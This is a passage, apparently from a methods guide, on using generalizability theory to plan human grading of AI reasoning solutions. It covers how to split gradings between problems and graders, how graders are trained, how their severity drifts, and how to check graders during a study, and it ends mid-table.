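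An author should keep validity as a criterion even if the total usually predicts it. The subscore test shows whether a separate score is informative on average, but validity is a required condition because of the solutions where the total predicts it wrongly. Other criteria that fail the test can be dropped, unless the total needs them for partial credit. The author should then try the shortened rubric on new solutions, since criteria chosen for doing well in one small batch will tend to do less well in the next.

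## Deciding how many graders and problems are needed

Once a rubric works in a pilot, the study's designer has to divide a limited number of gradings between problems and graders. Fifty gradings per model could mean one person grading its solutions to 50 problems, or five people each grading its solutions to the same ten. The better choice depends on why scores vary. If models do well on some problems and badly on others, more problems will help most. If graders disagree about which model is better, the study needs more graders.

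Generalizability theory is a method for measuring these sources of variation and predicting how reliable other designs would be. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam set out a version with two sources of error in 1965 and proposed using the estimates to design an efficient procedure for a particular decision. Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003) traces the defining account to *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. Shavelson and Webb's short 1991 primer covers the basics, and Brennan's 2001 textbook goes into more detail.

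### The parts of a score

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. In studies of model reasoning, it can be individual solutions or whole models. The other sources of variation, mainly graders and problems, are called facets. An object's universe score is the average it would get across every grader and problem the researcher would accept. As Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) stresses, each researcher decides what to accept. If one researcher accepted any mathematician with a doctorate as a grader and another accepted only former olympiad contestants, their results would apply to different groups of graders.

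Graders and solutions are crossed if every grader scores every solution. Problems are nested within graders if each grader has a separate set of problems. Some errors cancel out in a crossed design but not in a nested one.

The method starts with a generalizability study, or G study, which estimates the variance component for each source from a sample of gradings. A decision study, or D study, then uses those components to predict the reliability of designs with other numbers of graders and problems. The D study requires only arithmetic, so a designer can compare dozens of plans before paying for any of them.

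Brennan recommends a fully crossed G study because its components can predict the results of both crossed and nested designs. If each problem has its own graders in the G study, a researcher can't tell whether low scores on a problem came from generally strict graders or from graders who were strict only about that problem.

### Measuring individual solutions

Suppose four graders each score the same 40 solutions from 0 to 4. These scores, and all the variance components in the solution and model examples below, are illustrative. The solutions' average scores have a variance of 0.60, and the graders' average scores have a variance of 0.11. Removing the effects of solutions and graders leaves a variance of 0.40.

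An average over four graders still contains a quarter of the remaining variance, and an average over 40 solutions contains a fortieth of it. The researcher subtracts these amounts:

Variance for solutions = 0.60 − 0.40/4 = 0.50

Variance for graders = 0.11 − 0.40/40 = 0.10

The variance for graders measures differences in severity. The remaining 0.40 covers everything specific to one grader and one solution, such as overlooking a false step or deducting unusually many points for it. If n graders score every solution, the reliability of their average is:

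Coefficient for ranking = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40/n)

Coefficient for absolute scores = 0.50 / (0.50 + (0.10 + 0.40)/n)

| Graders per solution | Ranking | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Brennan calls the first the generalizability coefficient and the second the index of dependability. When graders are the only facet, the two are the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the intraclass correlation, respectively.

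When the same graders score every solution, differences in their severity lower only the absolute coefficient. If each solution goes to different graders, these differences also affect the ranking, and the coefficients for ranking fall to those in the last column.

Each extra grader helps less than the one before. For ranking, the second grader cuts the error variance from 0.40 to 0.20, while the third and fourth together cut it only to 0.10. Even with four graders, the standard error of an absolute score is about 0.35 points, so a solution that averages 2.8 could easily deserve a 3.

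### Measuring models

To rank models, a study averages each model's scores over many solutions. Grading mistakes on individual solutions then matter less, but the choice of problems matters more. For example, a model that is strong in algebra and weak in geometry will look better if the study includes many algebra problems.

| Source | Variance | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.04 | Real differences in average quality |
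| Model-by-problem | 0.30 | Models doing relatively well on some problems and badly on others |
| Model-by-grader | 0.01 | Graders favouring different models |
| Remainder | 0.25 | Anything specific to one grader's score for one model on one problem |

The table leaves out problem difficulty and grader severity because they affect every model equally when all models face the same problems and graders. If every grader scores every model on every problem, then with P problems and G graders:

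Error variance = 0.30/P + 0.01/G + 0.25/(P × G)

Coefficient = 0.04 / (0.04 + error variance)

Each design below uses 50 gradings per model. In the last design, each of ten graders scores every model on a separate set of five problems. The middle columns show how much each source contributes to the error variance.

| Design | Model-by-problem | Model-by-grader | Remainder | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
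| 50 problems, one grader | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.66 |
| 25 problems, two graders | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.65 |
| 10 problems, five graders | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| 50 problems, ten graders with five problems each | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.77 |

With one grader and 50 problems, the largest error comes from that grader's leanings towards particular models. If the total number of gradings stays the same, adding a second grader halves this error but also halves the number of problems, which doubles the model-by-problem error. The two changes almost cancel out. With five graders and ten problems, the study measures very precisely how the models do on those ten problems, but the results poorly predict how they would do on others.

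The last design does best because it averages over both 50 problems and ten graders. Only one person grades each solution, so every grading adds a new problem. The remainder is 0.005 in all four designs because it depends only on the number of gradings.

Adding gradings can't fully make up for too few problems or graders. With ten problems, an unlimited number of graders would give a coefficient of only 0.57. With one grader, an unlimited number of problems would give 0.80. If each grader takes five problems, the error variance for P problems is 0.60/P, so a coefficient of 0.80 requires 60 problems and 12 graders, and 0.90 requires 135 problems and 27 graders.

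The coefficients also imply a chance of ranking two models correctly. If the models' universe scores differ by 0.2 points and errors are normally distributed, the design with ten graders would rank them correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 84% for one grader with 50 problems and 77% for five graders with ten problems. A coefficient of 0.77 therefore leaves doubt about the order of models with close scores.

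The model-by-problem variance also includes luck, because each model submits one solution per problem and might do better or worse on another attempt. Grading a solution to a new problem is usually more useful than grading a second attempt at the same problem, because it reduces the error from the choice of problems as well as the error from luck, while a second attempt reduces only the error from luck.

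### Which grader scores which solutions

Using ten graders helps only if they all grade every model. Suppose a study has five models and gives each one its own pair of graders, who split its 50 solutions between them. Severity then no longer cancels out. If it has a variance of 0.05, the error variance rises to:

0.30/50 + (0.01 + 0.05)/2 + 0.25/50 = 0.041

The coefficient falls from 0.77 to 0.49, even with the same ten people and the same number of gradings. This layout can easily arise by accident if a team grades one model's output as soon as it is ready and recruits new graders for the next. Giving each grader all the models' solutions to a problem prevents it.

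Spreading problems over more graders also reduces the effect of a poor variance estimate. If the model-by-grader variance were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the coefficient for one grader and 50 problems would fall from 0.66 to 0.49. With ten graders, it would fall only from 0.77 to 0.74.

Absolute scores are harder to measure. A researcher comparing a model's average with a pass mark, or with results from other problems and graders, also has to count variation in problem difficulty and grader severity as error. Suppose the variance is 0.20 for problem difficulty and 0.05 for grader severity, and graders do not differ in how severe they are on particular problems. With 50 problems, the coefficient is then 0.35 for one grader and 0.66 for ten.

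Training ten graders takes longer than training one. Suppose training a grader takes as long as grading ten solutions. A study that trained only one grader would then have time to grade another 90 solutions, which is 18 more problems with five models. Its coefficient would rise only to 0.69, so ten graders would still be the better choice.

In the ten-grader design, only one person reads each solution, so nobody catches that person's oversights and the study cannot report agreement between graders. It also cannot separate the 0.30 for models and problems from the 0.25 for the remainder, and a designer needs the separate values to plan the next study. Having a second person grade all the models on ten of the 50 problems would provide this information for 20% more gradings.

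### When the problems are not a sample

The model coefficients above treat the problems as a sample from a larger set. If a researcher wants to know only which model does best on these particular problems, the problems are fixed, and the model-by-problem variation counts as part of what the study measures, not as error.

| Design | Other problems of the same kind | These problems only |
|---|---|---|
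| 50 problems, one grader | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 25 problems, two graders | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 10 problems, five graders | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 50 problems, ten graders with five problems each | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The design with ten problems moves from last place to first. Both of its coefficients are correct, but they support different claims. Ten problems could be of interest in themselves if they made up a complete competition paper, but most readers of a benchmark want to know how the models would do on similar problems, so the relevant figure is 0.52.

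Ordinary agreement statistics also treat the problems as fixed, because they compare graders on the same solutions. Brennan's 2003 paper analyses scores from a California science assessment in which three raters scored students on five practical tasks. The variance was 0.298 for students, 0.493 for student-by-task, 0.003 for raters, 0.000 for student-by-rater and 0.148 for the remainder.

Based on these figures, two raters' scores on the same task would correlate at about 0.84. But one rater's score on one task would have a reliability of only 0.32 as a measure of how well the student does on such tasks in general. The reliability is low because students did well on some tasks and badly on others.

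More gradings could produce less reliable scores. The coefficient for ranking students was 0.73 with five tasks and three raters (15 gradings per student), but it would be 0.82 with ten tasks and one rater (ten gradings). The Spearman–Brown formula, a traditional rule, predicts that doubling the number of observations would raise a reliability of 0.70 to 0.82. In this assessment, doubling the tasks from five to ten has that effect, but doubling the raters from one to two raises it only to 0.72. The formula treats all error as one kind, so it does not distinguish between adding tasks and adding raters.

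### Variance components from real graders

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared human and AI graders on 120 texts in Chinese. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two experienced human graders and seven AI models gave each text an overall score from 0 to 6 and separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use.

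The human scores for email replies show how misleading agreement can be.

| One human grader and one text | Stories | Email replies |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between graders on the same text | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Reliability across graders and tasks | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The graders agreed more on the email replies than on the stories, but a score for one reply was a slightly worse guide to a student's general ability to write email replies. Looking only at agreement would have made the email task seem more reliable.

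With two tasks of each type and two graders, the coefficient was 0.81 when the graders were people and 0.71 when they were AI models. The AI models differed less in average severity than the people did on both types of task, but their rankings of the students differed more. Graders with similar average severity can therefore produce unreliable rankings.

To reach 0.80, one grader needed four tasks of each type, while two graders needed only two. Both designs use eight gradings per student, but the design with one grader requires students to write twice as much, which is a serious burden. AI models can easily write more solutions, so there is less reason to limit the number of problems in a study of model reasoning, unless the problems are hard to write.

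*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) found much lower reliability when experts rated mathematics teaching from videos. The 63 raters had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. Hardy estimated how well one rating of one lesson segment measured a teacher's general quality. The reliability coefficients were between 0.09 and 0.15 on four criteria, including how well teachers explained ideas and responded to students' errors.

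These coefficients can be low even when the raters are competent, because a short segment is a small sample of someone's teaching, and variation between segments and lessons counts as error along with disagreement between raters. Likewise, one step of one solution would be a poor measure of a model's general reasoning, however carefully someone graded it.

None of these studies estimated variance components from people grading model reasoning. A designer could start with the illustrative figures above but should replace them with estimates from a pilot. The pilot could have four graders each score five models on 12 problems, for a total of 240 gradings.

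### Holistic and analytic scores under the theory

Researchers have also used generalizability theory to compare rubric formats, mostly on essays. Their results are mixed.

Swartz and colleagues (1999), in *Using generalizability theory to estimate the reliability of writing scores*, ran two studies of holistic and analytic scores. Reliability fell with fewer graders and when decisions depended on absolute scores instead of rankings. Both results follow from generalizability theory's formulas whenever graders make errors and differ in severity, so they apply to both formats and don't favour either.

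In *Integrated writing scores based on holistic and multi-trait scales* (Ohta, Plakans and Gebril, 2018), five raters scored 60 essays that university students had written from source texts. Scores from a rubric with several criteria were more reliable than holistic scores, and the criterion for use of sources was the most reliable.

Han and Huang (2017), in *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, found by contrast that holistic scores were as dependable as analytic ones after training. Ten raters scored 36 essays holistically and, three weeks later, analytically. Every rater used the holistic rubric first, so familiarity with the essays could have affected the analytic scores. Instructors had also chosen essays of high, medium and low quality to make the differences between them as large as possible, which raises the coefficients for both formats.

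Lin and Xiao, in *A Study on Rater Reliability Under Holistic and Analytic Scoring*, had 15 raters score 300 writing samples from a college English placement test. With either holistic or analytic scoring, one rater was enough to reach a coefficient of 0.8.

Another comparison uses the components that Song and colleagues published, which give the following coefficients for two human graders and two tasks of each type.

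| Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Overall (holistic) | 0.81 |
| Task completion | 0.78 |
| Delivery | 0.74 |
| Language use | 0.72 |

The overall score was more reliable than any one criterion, mainly because students' scores on it varied less from task to task. Adding graders would not reduce that variation. The error due to graders was about the same for the overall score as for delivery and language use. The table does not show how reliable an average of the three criteria would be, since that depends on how the criteria vary together.

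The multivariate form of the theory can answer this question. It estimates a variance for each criterion and a covariance for each pair of criteria, and does so separately for every source of variation. For an average of two criteria, the same formula gives both the real variation and the error:

Variance of the average = (variance 1 + variance 2 + 2 × covariance) / 4

For the difference between the criteria, which shows whether a model is stronger on one than the other, the formula is:

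Variance of the difference = variance 1 + variance 2 − 2 × covariance

Brennan's 2003 paper includes an artificial example in which ten people complete six tasks and get a score on two criteria for each. The components in that example give these results:

| Score | Real variance | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion | 0.368 | 0.209 | 0.64 |
| Second criterion | 0.369 | 0.256 | 0.59 |
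| Average of the two | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.66 |
| Difference between the two | 0.099 | 0.230 | 0.30 |

The errors on the two criteria correlate at 0.51, so averaging the two scores helps very little. If the errors had been independent, the coefficient for the average would have been 0.75. But correlated errors partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the coefficient for the difference is 0.30 instead of the 0.17 it would have been with independent errors. Correlated errors can therefore limit the reliability of a rubric's total score but do less damage to comparisons between criteria.

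The separate covariances also suggest how to reduce correlated errors. If a model's validity and completeness scores rise and fall together from problem to problem, the covariance appears in the model-by-problem component, and using more problems will reduce its effect. If a halo effect makes the scores move together, the covariance appears in the remainder, and having different people grade the two criteria would help.

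### The same trade-off in AI evaluation

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) summarise two recent studies of AI evaluation that recommend collecting more ratings per item instead of more items. For their own study, they resampled human ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness to simulate two models, one that responded like the human raters and one that gave random responses to a fraction of the items. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell which model was better.

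The best split between items and ratings per item depended on the measure. For safety, 1,000 ratings were enough to compare the models with the full range of human ratings, with 40 to 100 ratings per item. One rating per item worked best for comparing the models with the majority verdict on toxicity.

Many ratings per item make sense if the goal is to reproduce the range of opinion. If 30% of people find a comment offensive, a model should reflect that, and three ratings cannot show it. But when two graders disagree about a false step in a proof, they have often just noticed different things, so results about the range of opinion don't justify spending most of a proof-grading budget on repeated gradings. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites a 2026 result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, a large enough budget can favour labelling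 new items over relabelling old ones.

Pandita and colleagues also found that treating a rater's judgements as independent can make researchers overconfident. In the toxicity data, the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for these batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare majority verdicts from 500 to 2,500. Judgements in the ten-grader design are also not independent, because each grader's leanings affect all five problems they grade. The formula accounts for this by dividing the model-by-grader variance by ten, not 50.

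Collecting more data can make overconfidence worse. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers, and found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals for AI judges' results contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. More items narrow the interval but don't remove errors from the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions.

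The same thing would happen with one human grader. Suppose a researcher calculates a model's confidence interval only from how much its scores, relative to the other models' scores, vary between problems. With the illustrative components, a 95% interval would contain the model's relative universe score about 84% of the time with 50 problems but only 46% of the time with 500, because adding problems would shrink the interval around that grader's own view of the model.

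Messing also used D studies to decide how to allocate calls to AI judges. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, this roughly halved the estimation error for the same budget.

Spreading work over many judges can make the results worse if the analysis needs a separate estimate for each judge. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that when the total number of comparisons was small, adding judges could make the ranking worse, because each judge contributed too few comparisons to estimate their preferences reliably. With plenty of comparisons, more judges improved the ranking. The simple averages in the ten-grader design do not require an estimate for each grader, but five problems per grader might be too few for a more complex analysis.

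*AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI judges when each person labels only a few items, found that a study needs more items when its labels are yes-or-no or when each item has few labels.

### How far to trust the estimates

A G study with only a few graders gives very uncertain estimates of how much graders vary. Suppose a researcher estimates the variance in severity at 0.10. Even if each grader had scored enough solutions to reveal their severity exactly, and severity followed a normal distribution, the uncertainty would be:

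| Graders in the G study | 95% interval for the variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 to 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

With three graders, it is hard to tell whether graders differ slightly or enormously in severity. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reports a similar case using simulated scores from three AI judges. The estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

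Small samples can produce impossible estimates. With two human graders, Song and colleagues estimated the variance in severity on task completion at zero for stories and 0.017 for email replies, but the covariance between the two at 0.097. If graders do not differ in severity on stories, that severity cannot covary with anything. Variance estimates can also come out negative, and Song and colleagues replaced these with zero, so a zero in their table may only mean that the sample was too small to detect any variation.

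Having few models causes a similar problem. If the 0.04 for models were estimated from only five models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.014 to 0.33, even if everything else were known exactly. The coefficient of 0.77 for the ten-grader design could then be from 0.54 to 0.96. Adding a weak model to a group of strong ones would raise the coefficient.

The error variance does not depend on how far apart the models are, although it does depend on how consistently they perform. Brennan's 2003 paper therefore recommends reporting error variances and variance components along with any coefficient. For the ten-grader design, a report could give a 95% margin of error of about 0.30 points for the difference between two models, so that readers can judge the observed gap against it. The designer should also try a range of plausible values for the variance components and prefer a design that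 does well across that range.

All these calculations assume graders keep the same standard throughout the study. They also treat scores as evenly spaced, so the step from 0 to 1 counts the same as the step from 3 to 4. Kishore recommends checking results with a model for ordered categories when a scale is short or many scores are at either end.

A high coefficient does not show that the graders are measuring the right thing. If all graders give higher scores to polished writing, their preference counts as a real difference between models. Suppose this adds 0.02 to the variance between models, and polish is unrelated to sound reasoning. The coefficient for the ten-grader design would rise from 0.77 to 0.83, even though the scores would measure reasoning less well.

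Kishore built a bias of this kind into the simulated AI scores, so that longer answers got higher scores than the simulated human raters gave them. The reliability coefficients and the measures of agreement with people all looked good anyway. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of the answers. This check works only if the human raters do not share the bias. Comparing scores for polished and plain versions of the same argument can reveal such a bias in human graders.

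## Training graders and keeping their standard steady

The calculations for dividing gradings between people and problems assume that each grader applies the same standard throughout the study. Training brings graders' standards closer together, but some differences in severity remain. A grader's severity can also change during a study, which is called severity drift. If graders see one model's solutions early and another's late, drift can make one model look worse even when their solutions are equally good.

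### Selecting and training graders

Graders need enough knowledge to follow the argument, practice with the rubric on solutions that experts have already scored, a test on new solutions, and a pilot on real work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a thorough version of this process. Its graders labelled every step of three leading models' solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Most had advanced training in mathematics, and all had official solutions for reference.

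The team first labelled three solutions. It then went through samples with the graders over several rounds and revised the instructions in response to their comments. After this pilot, graders worked in batches so that the researchers could spot-check labels as they came in. The labels also went through three rounds of human review. The project took over 500 hours to produce 1,860 labelled steps in 200 solutions, or at least two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step.

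Under the instructions, graders had to label a step incorrect if it followed from an earlier mistake, whereas under the rubric for the divisibility proof, they count an error only once even if it carries forward. Both rules are reasonable, so graders won't know which one to follow unless their training covers it. The reviews probably caught many labeling mistakes, but someone who checks an existing label is not an independent second grader, because a plausible label is easy to accept.

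Training can work quickly. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how four undergraduates were trained to match an experienced instructor. The students scored answers to four statistics questions as 0, 1 or 2. On the first day they had only a model solution and a discussion of how to score. Over the next few days they watched a training webinar, wrote their own rubrics and tried each other's. On the fifth day they used a detailed rubric that experts had developed.

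By then, three of the four agreed with the instructor more closely than on the first day. The fourth, who had the most experience, had agreed well from the start. Ten weeks later, when everyone scored the fifth day's answers again, the students' agreement with the instructor had not declined. But practice, training and a better rubric all came in the same week, so the study can't show which of them helped. Agreement would also have stayed high if the students and the instructor had become stricter together.

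The regrading also shows how consistently each grader scored. Weighted kappa between a grader's first and second scores had a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.88 for the instructor and 0.46 to 0.68 for the least consistent student. One student's kappa was 0.66 with his own earlier scores and 0.73 with the instructor's. Training graders to score like other people can improve agreement only so far if they don't reproduce their own scores.

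Practice examples should cover the whole scale. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants first rated five practice questions with answers that had already been rated from 1 to 5. A test after the practice should record which errors graders found as well as their scores, because a grader can give the agreed score for the wrong reason.

Graders trained in separate groups can learn different standards. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* analysed 567 examination raters in 110 teams and found that accuracy depended partly on the team. When supervisors decided the correct scores for their own teams, the differences between teams looked smaller than they were. A project with several trainers should therefore test every team on the same solutions and compare their scores with those agreed by a single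 panel.

### Severity differences that survive training

Training usually makes graders more consistent without making them equally severe. In 1998, Weigle compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced essay raters before and after training. At first the inexperienced raters were more severe and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

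Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking describes similar results. Lunz, Stahl and Wright found significant differences in severity between judges who had all attended a three-hour training session on the criteria. Lunz and O'Neil found that judges of another examination mostly kept their own level of leniency over ten years, even though they were retrained before each session. Lumley and McNamara (1995) compared three sets of ratings from a test of spoken English over 20 months and found that raters' severity changed significantly. Training before one round of grading therefore doesn't guarantee that a grader will be equally severe in the next.

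Telling graders that they are too strict or too lenient can make them less accurate. In a study of A-level English marking that the review describes, feedback from a senior examiner made no difference to most examiners' later accuracy. A few who had been extremely strict or lenient at first became less accurate, possibly because they overcompensated. Showing a grader a particular solution and explaining its agreed score is probably safer than saying "be more generous", which could raise scores that were already right.

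### How much severity drifts

*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes between raters gradually departing from shared criteria within a session and raters applying the criteria differently in different sessions. A break or a discussion may help a tired grader, but checking whether a 5 means the same this week as it did last week requires a comparison across sessions.

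Congdon and McQueen (2000) found that many raters' severity drifted within seven days. As Meadows and Billington report the study, 16 trained raters scored writing, two to each piece, and rescored the first day's work at the end. Ten of the 16 differed significantly in severity between the first and last days. Daily estimates of severity also differed from a single estimate for the whole period. Statistical significance does not measure the size of the drift in points, but the result undermines any correction that assumes one fixed severity per rater.

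Such corrections can lose their value over time. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) covers four components of a clinical skills examination for US medical licensing. The researchers estimated raters' severity at one point, used the estimates to adjust later scores, and measured how much rater error this removed. Over several months, the adjustments could become much less useful, and in some cases counterproductive.

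A simple calculation shows how an adjustment can do harm. Suppose severity has variance V across graders at both times, and each grader's early severity correlates at r with their later severity. Without an adjustment, severity contributes V to the error variance of a later score. Subtracting the early severity leaves:

Remaining error variance = 2V(1 − r)

With r = 0.8, the adjustment reduces this error to 0.4V. With r = 0.5 it makes no difference, and with r = 0.3 it raises the error to 1.4V. Adjusting June scores for a grader's severity in January could therefore make them less accurate, even if the January estimate was perfect.

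Other studies found little drift on average. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report, compared markers of a national writing test for 14-year-olds in England with an expert panel over a series of checks. Most changes were not significant. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers started 0.4 of a mark too strict and became a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check. New markers started 0.9 of a mark too strict and became half a mark more lenient. The drift therefore brought both groups closer to the experts. The markers knew that these were checks and that they could lose their jobs, so they may have taken more care than usual.

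An average can also hide drift by individuals. If half the graders become 0.3 points stricter and half become 0.3 points more lenient, the average does not move. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011), which studied the monitoring of the same 2008 test, found no significant overall drift, but individual raters' severity was unstable over time. Whether researchers look for drift in the whole group or in each person may explain some of the conflict between studies.

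Results also differ across studies of longer periods. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that drift had a cumulative effect of less than one point on students' results, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which followed raters of an English examination from 2002 to 2014, found that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so one year's figures predicted the next year's poorly.

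Graders can also drift in ways that leave their average score unchanged. For example, a grader who at first uses every score from 0 to 7 and later gives almost only 4s and 5s may keep the same average but no longer separates good solutions from bad ones. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) developed statistics to detect changes in raters' accuracy and in how they use the levels of a scale. In scores from a 2002 Advanced Placement English examination, they found some raters who showed each kind of change.

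Recently graded work can shift a grader's standard too. In one experiment that Meadows and Billington describe, student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after grading five good essays than after grading five poor ones. Other researchers tried warning markers about this effect or giving them model essays, but neither removed it. The order in which models are graded could therefore cause drift. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) studies methods that devote more of the grading effort to the best models as results come in. It warns that graders who see better and better work may adjust their standard.

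### Drift in holistic and analytic scores

There is little direct evidence on whether holistic or analytic scores drift more. None of these studies followed the same graders' drift in both formats. Harik and colleagues only hypothesized that severity estimates might go out of date faster on some scales than others. In an experiment described in the Meadows and Billington review, the preceding essays influenced analytic and holistic marking equally, although the researchers had expected analytic marking to resist this influence better.

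Drift can differ between criteria. The Measurement Inc. study found that mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. A holistic score could hide such changes if they cancel each other out.

Differences in severity between graders show which criteria might be most at risk. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent conducting job interviews. Two reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on latency, where they had to judge how long a pause was too long, but agreed closely on whether the video froze. One was 0.79 standard deviations stricter on an overall index of the nine criteria yet flagged fewer critical failures, so a single severity figure per grader would have been misleading.

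The same may be true of proofs. Graders have little room to be harsh or lenient when they check whether a solution states that n³ − n has three consecutive factors, because that is a matter of fact. Their standards could more easily change when they judge whether a gap is "minor", which is a matter of degree. This would favour factual checklist questions when grading takes months, but it is inferred from differences between people, not from measured drift.

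### Mixing models within each session

Suppose graders become stricter over four weeks. Compared with the first week, they score the same work 0.1 points lower in the second week, 0.2 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth. Models A and B are equally good, and their solutions would average 5.0 by the first week's standard.

| Schedule | A's average | B's average | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A in week 1, all of B in week 4 | 5.00 | 4.70 | 0.30 |
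| 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of A in weeks 1 to 4, and the reverse for B | 4.90 | 4.80 | 0.10 |
| A quarter of each model every week | 4.85 | 4.85 | 0 |

If graders score all of model A's solutions before model B's, drift makes B appear 0.3 points worse. If all graders drift in the same way, adding solutions or graders only makes this false gap look more certain. Including the same share of each model's solutions in every session removes the gap, because drift then lowers both averages by 0.15 points.

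A random order works nearly as well. If two models have 50 solutions each and all 100 are shuffled and spread evenly over the four weeks, chance imbalances would typically create a false gap of only about 0.02 points. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a random order for this reason when two people labelled phrases in research papers. One of them labelled phrases "annoying" at a higher rate in a later batch, but the rise affected every group of papers alike.

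A practical schedule gives each grader all the models' solutions to one problem in the same session, and changes the order of the models from problem to problem. Any drift in the grader's standard between problems then affects all the models. Changing the order also stops one model from always coming last, when the grader is tired or has already seen the same mistake in other solutions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a balanced Latin square, a design in which each model appears equally often in each position. Because each participant had 620 answers to rate, the organisers asked them to rate no more than 60 per session.

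Even with mixing, both models still score 0.15 points too low, which matters if the study has a pass mark or compares its results with an earlier study. The drift doesn't cancel out between the models if graders become stricter about something one model does more often, such as skipping routine steps.

New models often arrive after grading has finished. Graders then need to rescore some of the old solutions, mixed with the new ones, before anyone compares the models. Donoghue and Sgammato study this kind of rescoring for tests that reuse the same questions in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. If the old solutions score 0.3 points lower on average than they did the first time, the new model's scores are probably too low by about the same amount.

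A team's average severity can change even if no individual drifts. In the job-interview study, a stricter reviewer joined two months in. By the last complete batch, that reviewer scored 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. From early May to that batch, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the raw average by only 0.13. Zhang and Esposito could separate the agent's improvement from the change in severity because one reviewer had scored recordings in every batch and shared nine batches with the newcomer. They recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches.

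### Checks during grading

A study can check its graders in several ways while the work is under way.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor solutions, which have agreed scores | Movement away from the agreed standard | Errors in the agreed scores |
| Hidden duplicates, which a grader scores twice without being told | Whether a grader is consistent, and in which direction scores move | Mistakes that the grader repeats |
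| Double grading | Differences between graders | Drift that all graders share |
| Charts of each grader's deviation over time | When a change began | Slow drift, if there are few checks |

Anchors and duplicates should look like ordinary work, because graders who recognise a test may take extra care. Anchors should also vary in quality, since flawless proofs alone cannot show whether graders have become stricter about small errors.

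In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people to grade 40 introductory programming assignments in two batches, on correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation. To check whether graders were consistent, they repeated one assignment from the first batch in the second without telling them. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. The two correctness grades differed by 1.79 on average.

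Repeating four grades exactly is a demanding test. If each grader had a 50% chance of repeating each grade, independently across criteria, we would expect only one or two of the 22 to repeat all four. One duplicate is also weak evidence about any individual grader. But the graders were also inconsistent with each other. Even with a shared rubric, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for the other criteria. Messer and colleagues conclude that graders also need training.

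The direction of label changes helps separate drift from ordinary inconsistency. In the study of phrases in research papers, each person labelled 80 hidden repeats. One kept 61 labels and changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which shows no sign of drift. The other kept 67 and changed to "annoying" twice and never away from it. This might be drift, but two changes are too few to tell. When a label is rare, a study needs many repeats near the boundary.

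To chart drift, a researcher subtracts the agreed score from the grader's score on each anchor, then plots the weekly average. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and graders drift as in the example of models A and B.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Expected range without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation caused by drift | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | |
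| One grader, nine anchors a week | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | −0.39 to 0.39 |
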